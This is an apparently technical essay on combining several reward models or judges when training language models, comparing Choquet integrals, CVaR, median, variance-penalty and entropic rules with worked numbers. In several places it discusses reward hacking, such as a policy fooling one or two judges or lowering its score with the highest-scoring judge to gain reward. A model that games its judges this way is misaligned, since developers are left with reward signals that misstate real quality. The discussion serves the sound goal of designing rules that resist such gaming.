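The responses (9, 9, 2) and (2, 2, 9) are each worth 3.4, but their even mixture, (5.5, 5.5, 5.5), is worth 5.5. In the table of corners, the first response does worst when judge 3 has a weight of 0.8, and the second when judge 3 has a weight of 0.2. Scoring them separately applies the least favourable weighting to each. The mixture is worth more because a single weighting must apply to both responses, and no weighting is the least favourable for both.

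The general result follows from the core theorem. The lowest value of a sum is at least the sum of the lowest values, so for a convex capacity and any mixing share a between 0 and 1,

$$C_v\big(ax+(1-a)y\big)\ \ge\ a\,C_v(x)+(1-a)\,C_v(y)$$

If two responses are equally good, a mixture of them is at least as good as either. Comonotonic responses gain nothing from mixing, since the same weighting is the least favourable for both. For example, (9, 6, 3) is worth 3.9 and (8, 8, 1) is worth 2.4, and their even mixture is worth 3.15, halfway between the two.

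The converse also holds. In *Subjective Probability and Expected Utility without Additivity*, Schmeidler (1989) restricts the independence axiom to comonotonic options and shows that a preference for mixtures is then equivalent to a convex capacity. De Giorgi and Mahmoud (2016), in *Diversification Preferences in the Theory of Choice*, report a more general version in which the person may also value each extra unit of money less than the one before. A preference for diversification then requires both a convex capacity and a concave utility function. When judges' scores already measure quality in equal steps, the preference comes entirely from the capacity.

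Principi, Wakker and Wang (2024), in *Anticomonotonicity for Preference Axioms*, require a person to like mixing two options only if the options move in opposite directions, as (9, 9, 2) and (2, 2, 9) do. Such pairs offer the most scope for hedging. The resulting condition on the capacity is weaker than convexity, because it applies the convexity inequality only to pairs of groups that don't overlap or that together cover the whole panel. The two conditions are equivalent for three judges, but the four-judge capacity above satisfies only the weaker one. They also show that if mixing such options never matters, and some standard conditions hold, preferences must follow expected utility. A developer who is unsure whether a fixed weighted mean is good enough can therefore concentrate on responses about which the judges take opposite views.

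A developer who is cautious in this sense likes hedges, so "hedge-averse" is the wrong term for them, although people sometimes use it loosely for anyone cautious. Aversion to hedging belongs to concave capacities, which reverse the convexity inequality. *Hypothetical Expected Utility* (Piermont, 2021) uses the term correctly for a confused contestant in the Monty Hall game, where the host opens one of two doors to reveal a goat. The contestant treats "the host opens door 2" as if it meant only "the prize is not behind door 2", and so values a bet on it at 2/3. They value a bet on the host opening door 3 at 2/3 for the same reason. Half of each bet pays 1/2 for certain, and the contestant values that at only 1/2, so they prefer either bet to the mixture. Using the highest weighted mean in the example core instead of the lowest has a similar effect. The responses (9, 9, 2) and (2, 2, 9) are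 then worth 7.6 each, while their mixture is still worth 5.5.

### One response or the whole policy

A language model cannot return half of one response and half of another, but a policy can choose between them at random. Suppose it returns (9, 9, 2) half the time and (2, 2, 9) the other half. A developer can score this policy in two ways:

$$\text{per response:}\quad \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[C_v(r(y))\big]=3.4$$

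$$\text{per policy:}\quad C_v\big(\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]\big)=5.5$$

Here r(y) is the score vector of response y. With a convex capacity, the per-policy value is never below the per-response value, by the same inequality that makes mixtures gain. The per-response value is an average over responses, so without a KL penalty some policy that always returns the same response is optimal. Under the per-policy rule, a random policy can be strictly better than always returning any one of its responses.

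On the ibuprofen question, where the dose, avoid and general answers are worth 3.9, 5.1 and 5, this changes which policy ranks highest. A policy that recommends the dose to a random half of users and warns the other half against it has average scores of (6, 6, 6). The per-policy rule therefore gives it 6 and ranks it above all three answers, while the per-response rule gives it 4.5 and ranks it below the general answer. Few doctors would approve of giving contradictory advice at random, although the average user would do equally well whichever judge was right.

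*Aggregate then evaluate* (Van Oosten and Wang, 2025) shows that a Choquet model can first turn an option into a single lottery, using the capacity to set the odds, and then evaluate the lottery. The example capacity turns both (9, 9, 2) and (2, 2, 9) into a 20 percent chance of 9 and an 80 percent chance of 2. Scoring each response separately in this way leaves out the fact that one does well precisely when the other does badly, and a random choice between the two identical lotteries is just the same lottery. The alternative order, which the paper calls evaluate-then-aggregate, first evaluates the option under each possible account of the world. For a policy, this means finding its average score from each judge before combining them, which preserves the effect of hedging.

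As with averages over prompts, the right calculation depends on whether the same weighting of the judges applies to every response. If it does, and the developer cares about average quality, randomizing gives protection and the policy is worth 5.5. If the judges may fail on different responses for different reasons, 3.4 is the safer value. The second case seems closer to reward hacking, where a certain phrase or format may fool one of the judges. Averages are also a poor measure when a single bad response can cause serious harm, because the user who receives it gains nothing from someone else's good response.

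Hedging can also take place over time. *Time discounting under uncertainty* (Bastianello and Faro, 2020) describes a firm choosing between solar and coal projects whose subsidies depend on an election. The firm may be indifferent between them at first, but if it will also get a tax cut should the Republicans win, solar becomes more attractive because it pays off if the Democrats win. A conversation with a chatbot has the same structure. If three judges score one turn (9, 9, 2) and the next (2, 2, 9), combining their scores turn by turn gives a total of 6.8, while adding each judge's scores first gives 11. The capacity therefore has no definite meaning until the developer decides whether to score turns, conversations or policies.

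### Does convexity capture aversion to ambiguity?

Epstein argues that economists shouldn't define ambiguity aversion as convexity of the capacity, as they often do. He gives two numerical examples based on Ellsberg's three-colour urn, with blue and green in place of black and yellow. People usually prefer betting on red to betting on blue, and betting on "blue or green" to betting on "red or blue".

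| Bet | First capacity | Second capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 8/24 | 1/12 |
| Blue, or green | 7/24 each | 1/6 each |
| Blue or green together | 13/24 | 1/3 |
| Red or blue, or red or green | 1/2 each | 1/2 each |

Convexity is neither necessary nor sufficient for Ellsberg's choices, which it is supposed to explain. The first capacity produces those choices but isn't convex, because the values of blue and green add up to 14/24, while "blue or green" has a value of only 13/24. The second capacity is convex but leads to the opposite choices, with blue above red and "red or blue" above "blue or green".

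The second example works because the capacity doesn't reflect what the player knows. Its core allows the probability of red to be anything from 1/12 to 2/3, although the player has been told that it is 1/3. Epstein shows that convexity implies aversion to ambiguity if all the distributions in the core agree on the events with known odds. His own definition compares a person with an imaginary one who assigns a probability to every event. The real person is ambiguity averse if they share all of the imaginary person's preferences for options with known odds over other options. Under some technical conditions, any increasing transformation of the capacity preserves this property, but such a transformation can create or destroy convexity while preserving the ranking of all bets.

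Epstein's objection matters less for judges than for urns. He objects to using convexity in settings that lack the mixtures on which Schmeidler based the definition, and he says that his examples don't count against the definition itself. Policies do have such mixtures, because they can randomize. We can therefore safely say that a convex capacity over a panel rewards hedging between the judges' scores. Whether it also represents the developer's ignorance depends on whether its core contains the weightings that the developer considers possible. If an audit has established that the safety evaluator deserves a weight of 0.4, a core that lets that weight vary from 0.2 to 0.8 describes the evidence badly, even though the capacity is convex.

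### New information and changed plans

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, attack these theories more broadly. They argue that anyone who treats Ellsberg's choices as rational must also accept as rational behaviour that most economists would call absurd, such as considering sunk costs or avoiding information. They also argue that the "beliefs" in these theories have little to do with what economists ordinarily mean by the word.

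The example capacity is enough to reproduce the problem. Response F has scores (9, 3, 3) and response G has scores (5, 5, 3). F is worth 3 + 6 × 0.1 = 3.6 and G is worth 3 + 2 × 0.2 = 3.4, so the developer prefers F. Suppose a free audit can reveal whether judge 3 is the reliable one.

If the audit confirms judge 3, both responses are worth 3 and the choice doesn't matter. If it rules judge 3 out, the developer has to update the core. The most common method applies Bayes' rule to each weighting separately, which here means dropping judge 3's weight and scaling up the other two so they sum to one. Judge 1's weight can then be anything from 1/6 to 5/6. F is worth 3 + 6 × 1/6 = 4 and G is worth 5, so the developer switches to G.

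The developer can foresee that the audit will leave them with G or a tie, whatever the result, even though they now rank F above G. By their present standards, they would do better to refuse the audit, or even to pay a little to avoid it. A fixed weighted mean never creates this problem. Here, both responses get a 3 from judge 3, so that judge's weight and score cancel out of the comparison, and the ranking is the same before and after the audit.

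The developer might promise to stick with F whatever the result of the audit. But F was the better choice only because judge 3 gave both responses a 3. If judge 3 had given both a 5, F would have been worth 4.4 and G 5, and the developer would have planned to choose G. So if the audit rules out judge 3, sticking with F makes the choice depend on a discredited judge's score, which is much like honoring a sunk cost.

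Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, replies that the seemingly unreasonable behaviour comes from trade-offs that arise naturally under ambiguity. The example fits this reading, since the developer objects to a choice they expect to make after receiving the information, not to the information itself. Turning down the audit is a crude way to commit themselves. People who face no ambiguity also have reasons to bind themselves when they expect their preferences to change. Still, a commitment problem caused by the scoring rule is a drawback of the rule, and developers who used a weighted mean would not have it.

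Recursive models remove the reversal by working backwards. The developer finds what each response will be worth after each audit result, then combines those values using the least favourable odds of the results. F will be worth 4 if the audit rules out judge 3, and 3 if it confirms judge 3. The core allows the chance of ruling out judge 3 to be as low as 0.2, so F is worth 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 3 = 3.2 beforehand. By the same calculation, G is worth 3.4. The developer now prefers G both before and after the audit, so has no reason to refuse the audit.

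This consistency has two drawbacks. First, the recursive calculation lowers the value of F from 3.6 to 3.2, because it allows combinations of odds that the core excluded. Judge 1's weight can in effect fall to 0.2 × 1/6, or about 0.03, although the developer had set a minimum of 0.1. Second, the value depends on which audit the developer expects. Auditing judge 1 instead of judge 3 would divide the possibilities differently and could change the ranking.

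This may not matter much for a single training run with a fixed panel, because the developer chooses the capacity once and a program applies it unchanged. It matters more for a laboratory that audits its judges between rounds and updates the capacity each time. That laboratory could use the recursive calculation for the audits it has planned. It should not skip an audit on the basis of the combined score, because finding out which judges are unreliable has benefits that a comparison of two responses leaves out.

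### Leaving room for optimism

The maxmin rule can be defended without assuming a taste for caution. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* distinguishes two standards for ranking options. The objective standard ranks one option at least as high as another if its expected value is at least as high under every distribution in the set. The subjective standard compares only their lowest expected values. It preserves every ranking the objective standard gives and also ranks the pairs that the objective standard leaves open.

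In the ibuprofen example, every weighting in the core gives the avoid answer a mean of at least 5.1, so anyone who accepts the core must rank it above the general answer, which is worth 5. The core doesn't settle whether the avoid answer is better than the dose answer, because the dose answer has the higher mean whenever judge 1 has more weight than judge 3, which the core allows. The maxmin rule picks the avoid answer only because it compares the lowest means, which are 5.1 for the avoid answer and 3.9 for the dose answer. Someone who accepted the same core but compared the answers by a different criterion would not be making a mistake.

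An alternative, the α-maxmin rule, values a response at α times its lowest weighted mean plus 1 − α times its highest. For (9, 9, 2) the lowest and highest means are 3.4 and 7.6, so with α at 0.75 the response is worth 4.45. An even mixture with (2, 2, 9) is still worth 5.5, so this hedge remains attractive. But hedging can also lower the value under this rule. The responses (10, 0, 0) and (0, 10, 0) are worth 2 each, while their even mixture, (5, 5, 0), is worth only 1.75. The rule is still a Choquet integral, but its capacity is no longer convex.

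Bardier, Dong-Xuan and Nguyen (2024), in *Hoping for the best while preparing for the worst in the face of uncertainty*, keep the pessimistic and optimistic evaluations separate. Their rule ranks one option above another only if its lowest and highest expected values are both at least as high as the other's. If neither option meets this condition, the options are incomparable. The two evaluations can use the same set of distributions or different ones.

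| Answer | Lowest mean | Highest mean |
|---|---|---|
| Dose | 3.9 | 6.9 |
| Avoid | 5.1 | 8.1 |
| General | 5 | 5 |

Using the example core for both, the avoid answer beats the dose answer on both counts, so this rule can rank two answers even when the weightings in the core disagree about them. It can't rank the dose and general answers against each other, because one has the higher ceiling and the other the higher floor. Bardier and his co-authors show that, under standard conditions, extending the rule to a complete ranking gives a version of α-maxmin. They also describe earlier two-self models, in which an optimistic self chooses a set of distributions and a pessimistic self then picks the worst distribution in that set.

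Mixed rules may describe people better than pure pessimism does. Bardier and colleagues cite work on models of this kind that combine caution about likely and moderately likely events with a liking for ambiguity about unlikely ones. But optimism is risky in a training signal for a language model, because it raises the value of a response that one judge scores very highly and the others don't. A response that exploits a flaw in one judge gets the same pattern of scores. Leaving some pairs unranked is more useful in screening, where a developer can send the incomparable cases to a person, than in training, which needs a number for every response. A developer who trains on the combined score therefore has to decide how much optimism to allow.

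## Which pessimistic rules in use are Choquet integrals

Developers usually combine reward models by taking the mean or the lowest score, or by subtracting a penalty for disagreement, without writing down a capacity. Some of these rules are Choquet integrals with convex capacities, so they reward hedging and have a core of permitted weightings, while others only resemble such integrals.

By Schmeidler's theorem, a rule is a Choquet integral if and only if it is monotone and additive for comonotonic score vectors. Its values for vectors of zeros and ones then give its capacity. We compare the rules on the response that scored (9, 9, 2), whose value under the example capacity was 3.4.

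### Weights that depend on rank

An ordered weighted average sorts the scores and gives each position in the order a fixed weight:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\omega_i\,x_{(i)}$$

Here x₍₁₎ is the lowest score, and the weights ωᵢ are non-negative and sum to one. *Aggregation functions for decision making* (2009) states that these rules are exactly the Choquet integrals that treat all judges alike. A group's weight then depends only on its size, and the weight of a group of s judges is the sum of the weights ωᵢ on the s highest scores.

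When a judge joins a group of s others, the group gains the weight of position n − s. Under convexity, this gain cannot shrink as the group grows, so a lower position must have at least as much weight as a higher one. One can also describe such a capacity by a curve Q that maps a group's share of the panel to its weight. *Elliptical Distributions-Based Weights-Determining Method for OWA Operators* (2018) notes that the highest convex curve is the straight line Q(x) = x, which gives the mean. Every other convex curve gives some groups less weight than their share, so a convex rule of this kind never exceeds the mean.

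For the mean, a group's weight is its share of the panel, so with three judges, a single judge has weight 1/3 and a pair has weight 2/3. This capacity is additive, so it satisfies the convexity inequality with equality, and its core contains only equal weights. It gives the scores (9, 9, 2) a value of 6.67.

For the minimum, every group has weight 0 except the full panel, which has weight 1. All the Möbius mass is therefore on the full panel, and the value is 2. Coste and colleagues point out that this worst-case rule has no setting to tune, but can reduce performance because it is conservative. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) applies the minimum to direct preference optimization, which fits the policy directly to the preference data without a separate reward model. The fitted policy implies a reward for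 each response. The paper's method fits several policies, corrects each one's implied rewards for the prompt, and takes the lowest corrected reward for each response.

A blend gives weight a to the mean and 1 − a to the minimum. Both are Choquet integrals of convex capacities. Because the Choquet integral is linear in the capacity, the blend is the integral of the blended capacity, which is also convex. With three judges and a = 1/2, this capacity gives a single judge weight 1/6 and a pair weight 1/3, so scores of 2, 9 and 9 combine to 2 + 7 × 1/3 = 4.33.

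Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, proposed training language models to maximise λ times the policy's performance on a "nominal" reward plus 1 − λ times its performance on the least favourable reward in a set. They worry that using the worst case alone gives mediocre results everywhere and depends too much on which reward functions the developer includes. In a small test problem with eight prompts and eight responses, they set λ at 0.4.

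This rule differs slightly from the blend described above because it takes the nominal reward from a single output head instead of a mean. Each of the reward model's several heads returns a score and a standard deviation, and the head with the smallest standard deviation supplies the nominal score. Suppose three heads score a response (9, 9, 2). With λ at 0.4, the blend is 0.4 × 9 + 0.6 × 2 = 4.8 if the first head has the smallest standard deviation, but 2 if the third does. Two responses with the same scores can therefore get different values, which no capacity on the scores alone can produce. If the same head always supplied the nominal score, the rule would be a Choquet integral with a convex capacity. Yan and colleagues also apply the minimum to the whole policy's average performance (the per-policy order of calculation), so a policy can score higher by hedging between responses.

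### The average of the lowest scores

In finance, conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average loss in the worst fraction of cases. Applied to judges, it is the average of the lowest fraction τ of the scores. With three judges and τ = 2/3, the rule drops the highest score and averages the other two, so (9, 9, 2) scores 5.5. With n judges, setting τ to 1 gives the mean, and any τ up to 1/n gives the minimum.

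The fraction may not correspond to a whole number of judges. The usual definition, the average of everything below a cut-off, then breaks down, as *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) explains for discrete sets of reward functions. A formula that works for any fraction is

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\tau(x)=\max_{\eta}\left\{\eta-\frac{1}{\tau n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\max(0,\,\eta-x_j)\right\}$$

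With τ at one half, the maximum for (9, 9, 2) is at η = 9, where the value is 9 − (2/3) × 7 = 4.33. This is a weighted average that gives the lowest score full weight and the next lowest half weight. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler estimate that rounds up to a whole number of cases, so here it would average the two lowest scores and return 5.5. The difference matters with only three judges, though it would hardly matter with a thousand data points.

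The capacity of CVaR is

$$v(A)=\max\left(0,\ \frac{|A|/n-(1-\tau)}{\tau}\right)$$

A group has no weight until its share of the panel exceeds 1 − τ, after which its weight rises linearly to 1, and this makes the capacity convex. With three judges and τ = 2/3, a single judge has weight 0 and a pair has weight 1/2. Löhr and colleagues also describe CVaR as the worst case over reweightings that multiply no probability by more than 1/τ. For a panel of n judges, the core therefore contains every weighting that gives no judge more than 1/(τn), which is one half in this example. The rule suits a developer who is confident only that no judge deserves more than half the weight. That limit may be easier to defend than six separate group weights.

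*Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2020) blends the mean with CVaR over a probability distribution of reward functions, which is close to taking CVaR over judges. The paper includes the mean because a system that considers only unlikely disasters can behave absurdly, such as a self-driving car that never joins a busy road. An equal blend of the mean and CVaR at 2/3 gives (9, 9, 2) a value of 6.08. The blend's capacity is still convex, even if the reward functions have unequal probabilities.

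*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes an objective that applies CVaR over responses rather than over evaluators. It averages the reward over the worst fraction of the responses a policy produces for a prompt. This protects against an unlucky draw from the policy, but not against a faulty reward model. If a policy always returns the same response and the reward model wrongly gives it a 9, the worst responses also score 9.

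### Why the median is not pessimistic

The median of three judges' scores is a Choquet integral, but its capacity is not convex, even though ignoring one extreme score may seem cautious. The capacity gives a single judge weight 0 and any pair weight 1. Convexity requires the weights of two groups' union and overlap to add up to at least as much as the weights of the groups themselves. The pairs {1, 2} and {2, 3} have a total weight of 2, but their union has weight 1 and their overlap, judge 2 alone, has weight 0.

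The core is also empty. Each pair of judges would need a total weight of 1, leaving zero for the third, but the three weights cannot all be zero. The median therefore isn't the lowest weighted mean over any set of weightings. It gives the scores (9, 9, 2) a value of 9, which is higher than their mean.

Mixing two responses can lower the median score. The responses (9, 9, 2) and (2, 9, 9) each have a median of 9, but their even mixture, (5.5, 9, 5.5), has a median of only 5.5. Mixing can also raise the median. The responses (9, 0, 0) and (0, 9, 0) each have a median of 0, but their even mixture, (4.5, 4.5, 0), has a median of 4.5. Among rules that select a score by its rank, only the minimum has a convex capacity.

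Developers do use the median. *DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi et al., 2026), a benchmark for legal consultations, uses a panel of GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to grade language models that act as lawyers. It excludes a judge when the model under test comes from the same vendor. The result is the median of the three scores, or the mean if only two judges remain. If the three judges would give (9, 9, 2), the full panel returns 9. Excluding the first judge lowers the result to 5.5, even though no judge's score has changed.

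The median is reasonable for a benchmark if each judge occasionally makes a gross error and the errors are independent, because the lone 2 is then more likely to be a mistake than a real flaw that the other judges missed. The median is a poor choice against a policy that searches for high scores, because the policy needs to fool only two judges to get a high median, however low the third judge's score is.

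Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, compared the mean, the median, the minimum and the mean minus one standard deviation on groups of five reward models. They wanted a conservative rule that returns a lower score when the models disagree. The mean and the median don't do this, since both return 6 for (6, 6, 6) and for (9, 6, 3). The minimum does, but they found that it performed worse than the alternatives.

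### How a higher score can lower the result

The variance-penalty rule starts from the mean r̄ and subtracts a multiple λ of the variance across the judges:

$$\bar r-\lambda\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(r_j-\bar r)^2$$

Coste and colleagues used the mean minus λ times the variance, with λ at 0.5 for best-of-K. When all three judges give a response 5, the variance is zero and the result is 5. If judge 3 raises its score to 9, the mean rises to 6.33 and the variance to 3.56, so the result falls to 4.56 even though no judge lowered its score.

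A Choquet integral cannot rank the scores (5, 5, 9) below (5, 5, 5), because adding a judge to a group never lowers the group's weight. If each judge represents a possible state of the world, (5, 5, 9) is at least as good in every state, so no weighting of the judges, however pessimistic, justifies ranking it lower.

The fault is not confined to large gaps. A small rise in judge j's score changes the result at the rate

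$$\frac{1}{n}\Big(1-2\lambda\,(r_j-\bar r)\Big)$$

This is negative once the judge's score is more than 1/(2λ) above the mean, which is one point when λ is 0.5. In the example, raising judge 3's score raises the combined score until judge 3 is 1.5 points above the others. Raising it further lowers the combined score, and beyond 3 points above the others, the combined score is lower than if judge 3 had given the response a 5.

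One defence of this rule is that a score far above the others suggests the response has exploited a flaw in that judge. That may often be true during training, and it would justify ignoring the extra points, but it is less clear why it would justify subtracting points that the other judges gave. A policy trained on this rule can increase its reward by making a response look worse to the judge that scores it highest, and if that judge is the reliable one, target quality falls.

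Subtracting the standard deviation instead doesn't solve the problem. If five judges, the panel size that Eisenstein and colleagues used, start with equal scores, each point added to one judge's score raises the mean by 0.2 and the standard deviation by 0.4, so the combined score falls by 0.2. The combined score also falls if one judge's score drops instead.

*Characterization, Robustness and Aggregation of Signed Choquet Integrals* (Wang, Wei and Willmot, 2017) studies rules that keep comonotonic additivity but drop monotonicity. The variance penalty is not in this wider class either. A score vector is comonotonic with itself, so under comonotonic additivity, doubling every score must double the result. Doubling (5, 5, 9) to (10, 10, 18) doubles the mean but quadruples the variance, so the result rises from 4.56 to 5.56 instead of 9.11.

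A developer can penalize disagreement and still have a Choquet integral by subtracting from the mean a multiple of the average absolute gap between pairs of scores. The result is an ordered weighted average. If the multiple is at most one half, no weight is negative and the capacity is convex. At one half, with three judges, the lowest score has a weight of 2/3, the middle one 1/3 and the highest 0. The value of (9, 9, 2) is then 4.33, and that of (5, 5, 9) is 5, the same as for (5, 5, 5).

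### An adversary who pays to change the weights

Hahami and colleagues derive the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty from one formula. They suppose that an adversary chooses a weighting q of the judges in order to make the response look bad. The adversary starts from equal weights and pays β times the KL divergence for moving away from them. The response's effective reward is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

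$$\min_q\left\{\sum_{j}q_j r_j+\beta\sum_{j}q_j\log(n q_j)\right\}$$

The first sum is the weighted mean and the second is the KL divergence from equal weights. To find the minimum, set the derivative with respect to each qⱼ equal to a constant μ, which enforces the condition that the weights sum to one:

$$r_j+\beta\big(\log(n q_j)+1\big)=\mu$$

It follows that qⱼ is proportional to exp(−rⱼ/β), so low scores get more weight. Write C for the mean of exp(−rⱼ/β) across the judges. Then log(nqⱼ) = −rⱼ/β − log C. When we substitute this into the objective, the scores cancel and what remains is

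$$\tilde r=-\beta\log\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}e^{-r_j/\beta}\right)$$

This is the entropic rule, named after a risk measure in finance. For scores of (9, 9, 2) and β = 1, the adversary puts 99.8 percent of the weight on judge 3. The weighted mean falls to 2.013, and the adversary's penalty adds 1.084, for an effective reward of 3.097.

When β is very large, moving the weights costs too much, so they stay equal and the rule gives the mean. When β is close to zero, moving them is almost free. All the weight then goes to the lowest score, and the rule gives the minimum. Between these limits, one can expand the formula in powers of 1/β:

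$$\tilde r=\bar r-\frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}+\frac{\kappa_3}{6\beta^2}-\cdots$$

Here σ² is the variance of the scores and κ₃ is their third central moment, which measures how lopsided they are. If the possible rewards follow a normal distribution, every term after the second is zero, which leaves the variance-penalty rule with λ = 1/(2β). A λ of 0.5 then corresponds to a β of 1.

| β | Weight on judge 3 | Entropic rule | Variance form |
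|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.35 | 6.61 | 6.61 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 5.49 | 5.58 |
| 1 | 0.998 | 3.10 | 1.22 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 2.11 | −47.8 |

All four rows are for (9, 9, 2). The two forms agree when β is large compared with the spread of the scores. At a β of 1, the variance form gives 1.22, although no judge scored the response below 2. This can happen because a normal distribution has no lowest value, so an adversary can shift probability towards rewards that no judge gave, whereas reweighting the three scores can't give a result below 2. Hahami and colleagues illustrate the same failure with ten reward models, eight of which score a suspect response highly while two flag it.

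One suggested correction is to add further terms to the formula when the scores are skewed. This may help when the spread is small, but it doesn't help here. At β = 1, adding the third term changes the value from 1.22 to −3.0, and then adding the fourth changes it to 4.4.

Despite these problems, Hahami and colleagues recommend the variance form as the default for small groups of reward models, because a few scores are not enough to estimate the higher terms. Even the variance estimate has a relative error of about 71 percent with five models. The variance form makes sense if the models are a random sample from the many that the developer could have trained, since the worst of those is probably not among the five. A value below the lowest score is then a guess about models that nobody trained. The form makes less sense for a fixed panel of a reward model, a prompted grader and a safety evaluator,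 because they were not sampled from a larger group.

They also recommend setting the adversary's β equal to the β that sets the penalty on the policy's movement during training, though they acknowledge that the two have different roles and need not be equal. When the two are equal, training multiplies the reference model's probability for a response by exp(r̃/β), which is the harmonic mean of the factors that the judges would have produced separately. The mean score produces their geometric mean. But in the variance form, raising a judge's score lowers the combined score once that judge is more than 1/(2λ) above the mean, and 1/(2λ) equals β here. At the β of 0.1 in the earlier training example, a judge's extra points would count against a response as soon as that judge was a tenth of a point above the average.

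Uncertainty does not by itself imply pessimism in this framework. Hahami and colleagues also give a Bayesian derivation, which averages exp(r/β) over the possible rewards and turns the same uncertainty into a bonus. With β = 1, the resulting value of (9, 9, 2) is 8.6. They choose the pessimistic version because they want to discourage reward hacking, so assuming an adversary is a policy decision rather than a claim about the judges.

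### Pessimistic and monotone, but not a Choquet integral

The entropic rule avoids the main fault of the variance penalty. Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra (2026), in *RVPO*, use it under the name SoftMin to combine up to 17 reward signals, most of them criteria from a marking scheme. They first standardize each signal across the responses to a prompt. Their coefficient k corresponds to 1/β. A small rise in one signal changes the result in proportion to

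$$w_j=\frac{e^{-k z_j}}{\sum_{\ell}e^{-k z_\ell}}$$

where zⱼ is the standardized score. These weights are always positive, so a higher score never lowers the result. Montero and colleagues also tested an explicit variance penalty with a multiplier of 1. Under that rule, a signal begins to count against a response when it is only half a standardized point above the average of the signals.

SoftMin also gives a noisy signal less influence than the minimum does. When Montero and colleagues replaced one criterion's labels with effectively random ones, the minimum gave that criterion 2.1 times an equal share of the weight, while SoftMin gave it 1.2 times. They still warn that SoftMin can amplify noise, because it concentrates weight on whichever signal is lowest, whatever the reason.

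The entropic value is not a Choquet integral, because it fails comonotonic additivity. That property requires the value to double when every score doubles, but doubling (9, 9, 2) to (18, 18, 4) raises the entropic value only from 3.10 to 5.10. It does behave like a Choquet integral with a convex capacity in that it is never above the mean and mixing two equally good responses never makes the result worse.

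In finance, this is the distinction between convex and coherent risk measures. Jia, Xia and Zhao (2020), in *Monetary Risk Measures*, call a measure of risk convex if it is monotone, responds one for one to a sure gain or loss, and assigns a mixture no more risk than the average risk of its parts. A convex measure is coherent if doubling a position also doubles its risk. *On E-Backtesting* (2026) gives the entropic measure as the standard example of a convex measure that is not coherent. According to *Inf-convolution and optimal risk sharing with countable sets of risk measures* (2020), a convex measure with comonotonic additivity must be coherent, which gives another proof that the entropic rule is not a Choquet integral.

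A Choquet integral with a convex capacity restricts the adversary to weightings in the core and penalizes none of them. The entropic rule allows any weighting, with a penalty that depends on the weighting. The penalty is largest, at β log n, when all the weight is on one judge, so the effective reward is at most β log n above the lowest score. With three judges and a β of 1, that limit is 1.10 points.

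This limit is useful when one judge's scores are much higher than the others'. The example capacity ranked (43, 2, 2) above (6, 6, 6). The entropic rule values (43, 2, 2) at only 2.41, because further points from judge 1 add almost nothing once the other judges' scores are much lower.

The disadvantage of the entropic rule is that its pessimism depends on the units. With β at 1, it values (4, 4, 4) at 4 and (9, 9, 2) at 3.10, so it ranks the first response higher. If the judges reported the same opinions on a scale from 0 to 1, the values would be 0.4 and 0.61, and the ranking would reverse unless β were multiplied by ten. A Choquet integral ranks responses the same way after any common rescaling.

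The entropic rule also rewards mixing that provides no hedge. An equal mix of (9, 9, 2) and (5, 5, 5) is (7, 7, 3.5). The two original vectors are comonotonic, so a Choquet integral gives the mix the midpoint of their values, which is 4.2 with the example capacity. The entropic rule gives the mix 4.54, above its own midpoint of 4.05, because it penalizes a gap more than twice as much as a gap half the size. A developer who uses it to compare averages over several prompts or conversation turns will therefore see some apparent gains that come only from diluting the gaps.

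The better rule probably depends on how much the developer trusts the scale. If a point on the scale has a stable meaning and extreme scores are the main worry, the entropic rule has an advantage. If the scale is arbitrary, a Choquet integral is safer. Hahami and colleagues suggest CVaR when the rewards have heavy tails, because the exponentials in their formula then become unstable.

The rules in common use share another weakness, which neither choice affects much. In their standard forms, they treat the judges as interchangeable, so they give (9, 2, 9) and (9, 9, 2) the same value, while the example capacity gives them different values. The table below shows the weights of any one judge and any pair of judges on a panel of three.

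| Rule | Weight of one judge | Weight of two judges | Type | Value of (9, 9, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1/3 | 2/3 | Convex (additive) | 6.67 |
| CVaR, lowest two-thirds | 0 | 1/2 | Convex | 5.5 |
| Half mean, half minimum | 1/6 | 1/3 | Convex | 4.33 |
| Mean minus half the average gap | 0 | 1/3 | Convex | 4.33 |
| Minimum | 0 | 0 | Convex | 2 |
| Example capacity | 0.1 or 0.2 | 0.2 or 0.5 | Convex | 3.4 |
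| Median | 0 | 1 | Choquet, not convex | 9 |
| Entropic rule, β = 1 | None | None | Monotone and pessimistic, not Choquet | 3.10 |
| Mean minus standard deviation | None | None | Not monotone | 3.37 |
| Variance penalty, λ = 0.5 | None | None | Not monotone | 1.22 |

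## Common scales and the choice of capacity

In the examples so far, a 9 from one judge meant the same as a 9 from another. Reward models do not share a scale by default, and pessimistic rules depend on a shared scale far more than averages do. A developer who has found one must still choose a weight for every group of judges.

### What preference data leave open

Because the Bradley–Terry formula uses only score differences between responses to the same prompt, preference data determine a reward model only up to a constant for each prompt:

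$$r'(x,y)=r(x,y)+c(x)$$

With a single reward model, adding a constant to the scores of all responses to a prompt doesn't change which response best-of-K picks. It doesn't change the ideal policy either, because it multiplies every response's probability by the same factor, which cancels in normalization. A weighted mean also keeps the same ranking, since adding c to the scores of a judge with weight w raises the mean of every response to that prompt by wc.

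The minimum lacks this protection. Suppose two responses score (2, 9, 9) and (6, 6, 6), where judge 1 is the reward model, and suppose training could equally well have produced a reward model that scores every response to this prompt 5 points higher.

| Rule | (2, 9, 9) | (6, 6, 6) | After adding 5: (7, 9, 9) | After adding 5: (11, 6, 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 6.67 | 6 | 8.33 | 7.67 |
| Minimum | 2 | 6 | 7 | 6 |
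| Example capacity | 5.5 | 6 | 8 | 6.5 |

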